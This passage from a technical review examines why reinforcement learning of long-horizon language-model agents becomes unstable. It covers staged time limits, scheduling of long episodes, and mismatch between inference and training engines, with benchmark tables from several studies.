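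Liu and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt early and graded whatever the agent had produced. The time limit was two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. The shorter limit gives the model feedback sooner, but it also favours work that produces results within two hours. A careful experiment that takes three hours would earn the agent no credit until the second stage.

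The results on PaperBench, a test with 20 papers to reproduce, were:

| Stage | Average score | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| General supervised training | 38.6 | 1.5 hours |
| Demonstrations of long attempts | 55.9 | 8.9 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 | |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 | |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 | |

Most of the agent's gains in score and persistence came before reinforcement learning, from imitating demonstrations, which doesn't require a reward. The demonstrations, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were too long for the model to read at once, so Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each. Training on these pieces added 17.3 points and raised the average number of steps from 115 to 733. The three stages of reinforcement learning added another 6.7 points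 in total.

The score rose with each longer limit, but each stage also added more training, and Liu and colleagues compare only the successive stages. To show that raising the limit gradually was better, they would need to compare it with a run that had a six-hour limit from the start and the same total amount of training. The skills carried over to other tests, though only slightly in software. After reinforcement learning, the agent fixed 314 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and solved eight of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from seven.

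Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *AgentGym-RL*, though with much shorter episodes. They trained an agent to answer questions with a search engine, and compared fixed limits on the number of steps with a limit that rose during training. With a fixed limit of ten steps, the agent learned faster at first, then collapsed. With a fixed limit of five, training was stable but stopped improving early. Raising the limit in stages gave the best final result.

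They also tested 7-billion-parameter agents in five environments, with these success rates or scores:

| Environment | Before training | Ordinary training | Limit raised in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Deep Search (questions) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
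| SciWorld (science experiments) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

Ordinary training produced most of the gain in every environment. The stages added between 2 and 6.5 points. None of these differences is large given the size of the test. On WebArena, for example, the agent completed 13 of 50 tasks with the stages and 11 without them. But all five differences favor the stages, so a small real benefit is plausible.

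Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse with ten-step episodes to noisy updates, poor credit assignment and the reinforcement of useless behaviour, but they did not test these explanations separately. Ten steps is also very short compared with the other tasks in this section, and agents elsewhere have trained on 50 steps without collapsing. The number of steps at which training becomes unstable depends on the model, the task and the method.

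A short limit can also make success rarer, as Wang and Ammanabrolu's results with ten tool calls suggest. Starting with short episodes makes sense only if the agent can earn some reward in them. In KLong, the judge could grade unfinished code, so even a two-hour attempt at a 12-hour task earned a useful score. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, some tasks were easy enough to complete in a few steps. If a task is long and its reward is all-or-nothing, a short limit would make every episode fail.

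### Hours of waiting

Stopping episodes early is one response to the delay in clock time. Another is to let them run and organise the work so that fewer processors stand idle, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did at Alibaba in *QwenGyre*. Their agents build whole software projects from written descriptions, a task measured by NL2RepoBench. With a 122-billion-parameter model, an episode took 1.9 hours on average. Training compares 16 episodes of each task and can't use any of them until the slowest finishes. The slowest took 3.0 hours on average.

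Developers usually organise such training in one of two ways. They can reserve some processors for running agents and others for updating the model, but the second group is often idle while it waits for finished episodes. Or they can switch all the processors between the two jobs, but then most sit idle while the last few agents finish. As episodes end, QwenGyre moves processors a few at a time from running agents to updating the model, and the remaining agents continue without interruption on the other processors.

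QwenGyre took 75 hours to complete 48 updates of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The same number took 135 hours with reserved processors and 91 hours when all the processors switched together. Across all the tests, QwenGyre was between 1.21 and 1.85 times as fast as the alternatives. Training scores were about the same after the same number of updates, so the scheduling saved time without changing how much the model learned from each one. Better scheduling can shorten the wait for a late reward, but it doesn't identify which of several hundred steps deserved the credit.

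Over those 48 updates, Qwen 3.8 improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on NL2RepoBench with one score per episode and no critic. Like Mehta and colleagues, Alibaba used GSPO, with groups of 16. Yang and colleagues had argued that comparing groups becomes impractical on long tasks because each comparison has to wait for its slowest episode. Alibaba's training did have these delays, but a graded score and enough computing power were sufficient for the method to work.

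These episodes were far longer than T1's typical training episodes. They ran to about 700,000 tokens, and in 61% of the tasks with complete records, the longest of the 16 attempts took at least four hours. That is the agent's running time, and a skilled person might need much more or much less time to build the same project. Qwen 3.8 already scored 52.5% before this training, so developers had built agents that can do much of this work despite late rewards.

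Wang and colleagues also graded the work of agents that ran out of time, using tests that another model had written independently. Giving every unfinished attempt a zero would have scored a nearly complete project the same as no work at all. If the grading failed, the software tried again, and it dropped the episode from training if time ran out before it had a valid score. A missing score gives no information about the quality of the work, so counting it as zero could have penalised good actions.

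Fewer than 1% of the 122-billion-parameter model's episodes ran out of time in this way. Such timeouts were much more common with Qwen 3.8. In 38% of the tasks with complete records, the longest attempt ended without a usable score, even though Alibaba had extended the time limit. As at Tencent, the slowest attempts were the most likely to drop out of training.

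## Instability that comes from the training system rather than the reward

Large training runs usually keep one copy of the model in an inference engine, which generates episodes as fast as possible, and another in a training engine, which computes the updates. The two engines round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that the push for faster inference had made this mismatch an unnoticed cause of failed training, particularly for reasoning models and agents. If so, some of the instability that researchers attribute to sparse or delayed rewards comes from this mismatch instead.

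Most of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about a mathematics problem. The two engines' outputs nearly matched for most of its tokens, but after "The problem states", the inference engine ranked "that" highest, while the training engine ranked a colon and a line break highest.

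### What a wrong denominator does to an update

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote the episodes. To allow for this, they multiply each token's advantage by a ratio:

r = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

The ratio r = π_new/π_old divides a token's current probability by its probability when the agent wrote it. With a typical limit of 0.2, training stops reinforcing a token in a successful episode once r exceeds 1.2. In a failed episode, training stops discouraging a token once r falls below 0.8, but there is no limit on high values of r.

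Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 1%, and an update raises it to 1.1%. The ratio of new to old probability should be 1.1. But if the inference engine gave the token only 0.2% with the original parameters, and that figure is used as the denominator, the ratio is 5.5. If the episode succeeded, the ratio is over the limit and the token gets no reinforcement. If the episode failed with an advantage of −0.58, the token gets a push of −3.2 instead of −0.64, which is five times too large.

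The training engine can instead recompute the denominator. The ratio is then 1.1, which looks normal, but the inference engine still sampled the token with only a fifth of the probability that the training engine assigns to it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this second error separately with a mismatch ratio, k, which is the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's for the same parameters. Here k is 5. Multiplying each token's update by k corrects the error on average, but a few tokens with very large values of k can then dominate the update. Developers therefore usually cap k, which leaves part of the error uncorrected.

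### The same training with and without the mismatch

The researchers who traced that sentence also built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on DAPO's mathematics problems, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The reward was the same in both runs.

With vLLM, the model improved until about update 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward kept rising to 0.753 and the AIME 2024 reward to 0.534. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can make training collapse.

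A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO also stayed stable with VeXact, at a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the inference engine supplied the denominator. When the training engine recomputed the denominator, the reward eventually fell to almost zero. Capping k and discarding answers with a large total mismatch brought the vLLM run close to the VeXact one.

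Using the inference engine's probabilities did not prevent the decline, because the training engine still computes the updates. An update that makes a token more likely in one engine can make it less likely in the other. Early in one run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training, rather than being fixed numerical noise. Its remedy is to reduce the size of updates by halving the learning rate at intervals. On this view, the mismatch depends on how fast the model changes as well as on the software.

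### Why more steps make it worse

All of these experiments used single-answer mathematics. Agent episodes add other sources of mismatch, including the way the agent software processes text. After each step, the software typically converts the model's tokens into text, looks for a command, adds the result and converts the whole conversation back into tokens. The same text can correspond to different tokens. For example, a model might write "unusable" as "un" and "usable", and the software might convert it back into a single token. The training engine would then score a token that the model never generated. The software may also change the spacing in a command or delete reasoning from earlier steps. Each change alters the context for every later token.

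Tool output can also lead the model into unfamiliar text, where it is less sure what to write next. Yu and colleagues' formula shows why this matters:

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

Here p is the training engine's probability for the token, and e^ε is the factor by which the engines' odds for it differ. If the odds differ by a factor of two, k is 1.01 for a token with a probability of 99%, which is a negligible error, but 1.9 for a token with a probability of 10%. Yu and colleagues found that the size of the difference in odds hardly depended on how confident the model was, so the same numerical noise distorts uncertain tokens far more.

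Errors also add up over an episode. *T1* puts a long episode at roughly 10,000 trained tokens and reports an average gap of 0.021 between the engines' log-probabilities before its fixes. If each token's error were that size and random in direction, the total would typically be 0.021 × √10,000 = 2.1, so the engines would disagree about the probability of the whole episode by a factor of about eight (e^2.1). For a 500-token answer, the factor would be about 1.6.

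PPO and GRPO weight tokens separately, so they don't multiply the update by this factor, but they also don't correct for it. An agent can reach some situations much more or less often than the training engine's probabilities imply, even if each token's ratio is nearly right.

The model's design can also cause mismatch. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. T1 has 256 experts in each of 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. If the eighth and ninth choices are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, so the two engines run the token through different experts. Yu and colleagues found that disagreements between the engines stayed small in a conventional model but were occasionally very large in a mixture of experts. This also happens with single answers, but longer episodes give it more chances to occur.

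### T1's two fixes

Yang and colleagues dealt with the first problem by training on the exact tokens that the model had sampled. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) calls this principle "token-in-token-out". The inference engine passes the token IDs to the training software, which joins the steps together without re-encoding the model's responses. In a check of 1,402 samples, none of the tokens that contributed to the update had changed. However, the context differed for 2.6% of tokens, because the training engine used the original version of some earlier text while the agent had seen a re-encoded version.

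To address the second problem, the inference engine recorded which experts it used for each token, and the training engine used the same ones. The router could still learn how much weight to give each chosen expert. The records take about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a 33,000-token episode, and add less than 3% overhead to generation.

Together, the fixes cut the average gap in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013, which means the typical error in a token's probability fell from about 2.1% to 1.3%. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in arithmetic that neither fix addresses. The gap also includes the change in the model from one update, which isn't an error.

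Yang and colleagues don't report how well the agent would have learned without the fixes, or how much each one contributed. An average can also hide the few large disagreements that do the most damage. The result shows that the fixes reduced the mismatch, but not that they prevented a collapse or raised T1's benchmark score.

### When tool output leads to gibberish

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. Training was smooth when the model wrote only one response, but performance collapsed amid very large updates when it could see the result of its code and continue for several steps.

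The instability was traced to tokens that the model gave very low probability. In one episode, the text returned by Python was unlike the model's earlier training data. The model's responses in the second and third steps then contained increasingly unlikely tokens, and the fourth was nonsense. Masking the tool output kept the model from learning to predict it, but the output still affected what the model wrote next.

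Unlikely tokens can cause large updates in two ways. If π_old is tiny, even a small absolute change in probability can produce a huge ratio, and nothing limits that ratio in a failed episode. Unlikely tokens also cause larger updates when the ratio is exactly 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, Xue and colleagues' formula implies that sampling the unlikely one changes the model's raw scores for the two tokens 99 times as strongly as sampling the likely one. This problem is separate from disagreement between two engines, but it affects the same ratio and can occur at the same time.

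Their remedy was to discard every episode with a "void turn", a step that contained neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Such steps were rare in successful episodes. The table compares this method with other approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures for the other runs are their best scores within 1,000 updates, because their training was unstable.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
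|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training over several steps | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Leave out the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Leave out tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn, but still train on the episode | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Discard episodes with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Discarding these episodes more than doubled the AIME score without changing the reward. But leaving out the tokens with the highest ratios should have helped much more than it did if extreme ratios were the whole problem. Xue and colleagues say that thresholds for such filters are hard to tune, and they also attribute the instability partly to coarse credit assignment. When a late step is nonsense, GRPO penalizes the sensible early steps as well, which can teach the model to avoid using several steps. Discarding the whole episode removes both the extreme tokens and the misplaced penalties,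 so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Training on a different history

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between generation and training "a fundamental source of instability" for agents. The mismatch is in the text the model reads, not in the arithmetic. An agent often works from a shortened or summarized history to save space. If training then scores its responses against the full history, the numerator and denominator of the importance ratio are probabilities of the same response given different prompts.

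Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO) records the exact prompt at each step and reuses it in training. It also changes how it assigns credit, starting from one complete episode, training the last step first and working backwards. At each step, it restores the environment, has the agent try several alternatives from that point, and compares their final results. Because the later steps have already been trained, the agent is less likely to follow a good early action with mistakes.

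Li and colleagues measured the average ratio between each token's probability in training and in generation. On mathematics tasks, the ratio stayed at 1.0 with RTPO but started at 0.89 with GRPO and rose to 0.97 after 30 updates. On questions that required web searches, it started at about 0.83 or lower with GRPO. A ratio of 0.89 is a gap of about 0.12 in log-probability, more than five times the gap in T1 before its fixes. Training on a different history can create a much larger mismatch than rounding does.

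With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight benchmarks was 37.0% before training, 53.7% with GRPO, 57.7% with SeeUPO, an existing method that trains step by step, and 61.7% with RTPO. The paper reports that RTPO improves on GRPO by 21.50% and on SeeUPO by 10.76%, but these figures are differences between each method's gain as a percentage of the untrained model's score. RTPO's actual score is 8.0 percentage points higher than GRPO's and 4.0 higher than SeeUPO's. GRPO gained almost 17 points despite the mismatch, so the mismatch did not prevent learning here. RTPO changed the credit assignment and the freshness of the data as well as the prompts, so its lead can't be attributed to matching prompts alone.

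### Long single answers collapse too

In *Sparrow*, Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the size of the mismatch. They trained models on mathematics answers of up to 37,000 tokens, about twice the length of T1's average training episode late in its run. To generate answers faster, the inference engine used sparse attention, so the model used only part of the earlier text for each new token. The training engine used all of it. With a fixed limit on how much text the model could use, the mismatch grew as the answer got longer.

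Agreement is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the smaller of the two engines' probabilities, so identical predictions score 1. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training was stable when the model could consult 4,096 earlier tokens and collapsed when it could consult 2,560, yet average agreement was almost the same, at 0.977 and 0.968. Most tokens matched almost perfectly in both runs, so the minority that matched badly had little effect on the average.

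Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at the fifth percentile, the level of agreement that 95% of tokens exceed. They kept it constant by giving the model access to more text as its answer grew. Training remained stable for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters when the fifth percentile was about 0.86 or higher. The same threshold worked for a 14-billion-parameter model and for programming tasks.

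To test whether better rewards could rescue a run with too much mismatch, they generated extra answers and filtered them until the average reward was higher than in ordinary training. The model still didn't recover. Zhou and colleagues found that, at 37,000 tokens, even runs without sparse attention crashed unless they used a capped correction for mismatch. Length can therefore destabilize training even when the task is a single answer with no environment or intermediate steps.

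### Data from an older model

By the time training uses an episode, the model that generated it may also be out of date. Developers often generate the next batch while the model is still learning from the current one, to avoid leaving processors idle. T1's data was always exactly one update old. In a less tightly controlled system, training updates the model on short episodes while longer ones are still running, so the longest episodes are the most out of date.

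This is a real difference between two versions of the model, unlike a disagreement between engines, and the ratio in PPO and GRPO can partly correct for it, though less reliably as the versions drift apart. Yang and colleagues cite mathematics experiments in which GRPO and GSPO collapsed when the data was eight updates old. Rewarding each step would not prevent this unless the software also updated the model before the episodes finished.

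Li and colleagues tested the effect by comparing ordinary RTPO, which generates new continuations after each update, with a version that reused old ones and corrected the ratio. On three sets of web-research questions, the agent got 64 of 403 right with new continuations and 44 with old ones, a difference of about two standard errors. On a fourth set of 2,096 questions, which usually needed shorter searches, the two versions scored about the same, 12.1% and 12.5%. These results are consistent with old data doing more harm in longer episodes, but generating new continuations also takes more computation.

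### How much of the blame moves

These results make the instability of long episodes weaker evidence that late rewards are the cause. Mismatch tends to grow with the number of tokens and steps, whether the reward comes at the end or along the way. Comparing only short tasks with long ones can't separate the effect of mismatch from the effect of late rewards, so developers should measure the mismatch before they redesign the reward.

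Mismatch can't explain every failure, though. If every episode in a group scores zero, GRPO has no learning signal for a wrong ratio to distort, and better software would not create one. Mismatch that builds up over an episode is also unlikely to explain *RAGEN*'s collapse in Bandit, where each episode was one short response.

The two causes, coarse credit and mismatch, can also reinforce each other. A single score for the whole episode gives a negative advantage to every token in a failure, including very unlikely tokens, whose ratios can grow without limit. Finer credit might reduce the damage from mismatch, and reducing the mismatch might make coarse credit easier to tolerate.

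Separating the effects of the mismatch from those of the reward requires removing the mismatch and then changing only the reward, which none of these studies does. RTPO comes closest. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave every method the full history during both generation and training, then compared four ways of assigning credit from the same final reward. RTPO's version averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 78.2%, 76.3% and 74.7% for the others. The differences are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The comparison also left out ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't show how much worse an agent performs when every step gets the same credit.

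Scores in this experiment were much higher than in the main one, where RTPO averaged 53.4% on the same four benchmarks. RTPO's prompts had no mismatch in either experiment, so its improvement of almost 26 points must have come from something else, most likely from letting the agent see its full history.

T1's runs with all-or-nothing and graded rewards can't settle the question either, because they differed in the expert fix as well as the reward. VeXact could remove the numerical mismatch from a comparison of rewards, but its published experiments cover only mathematics.
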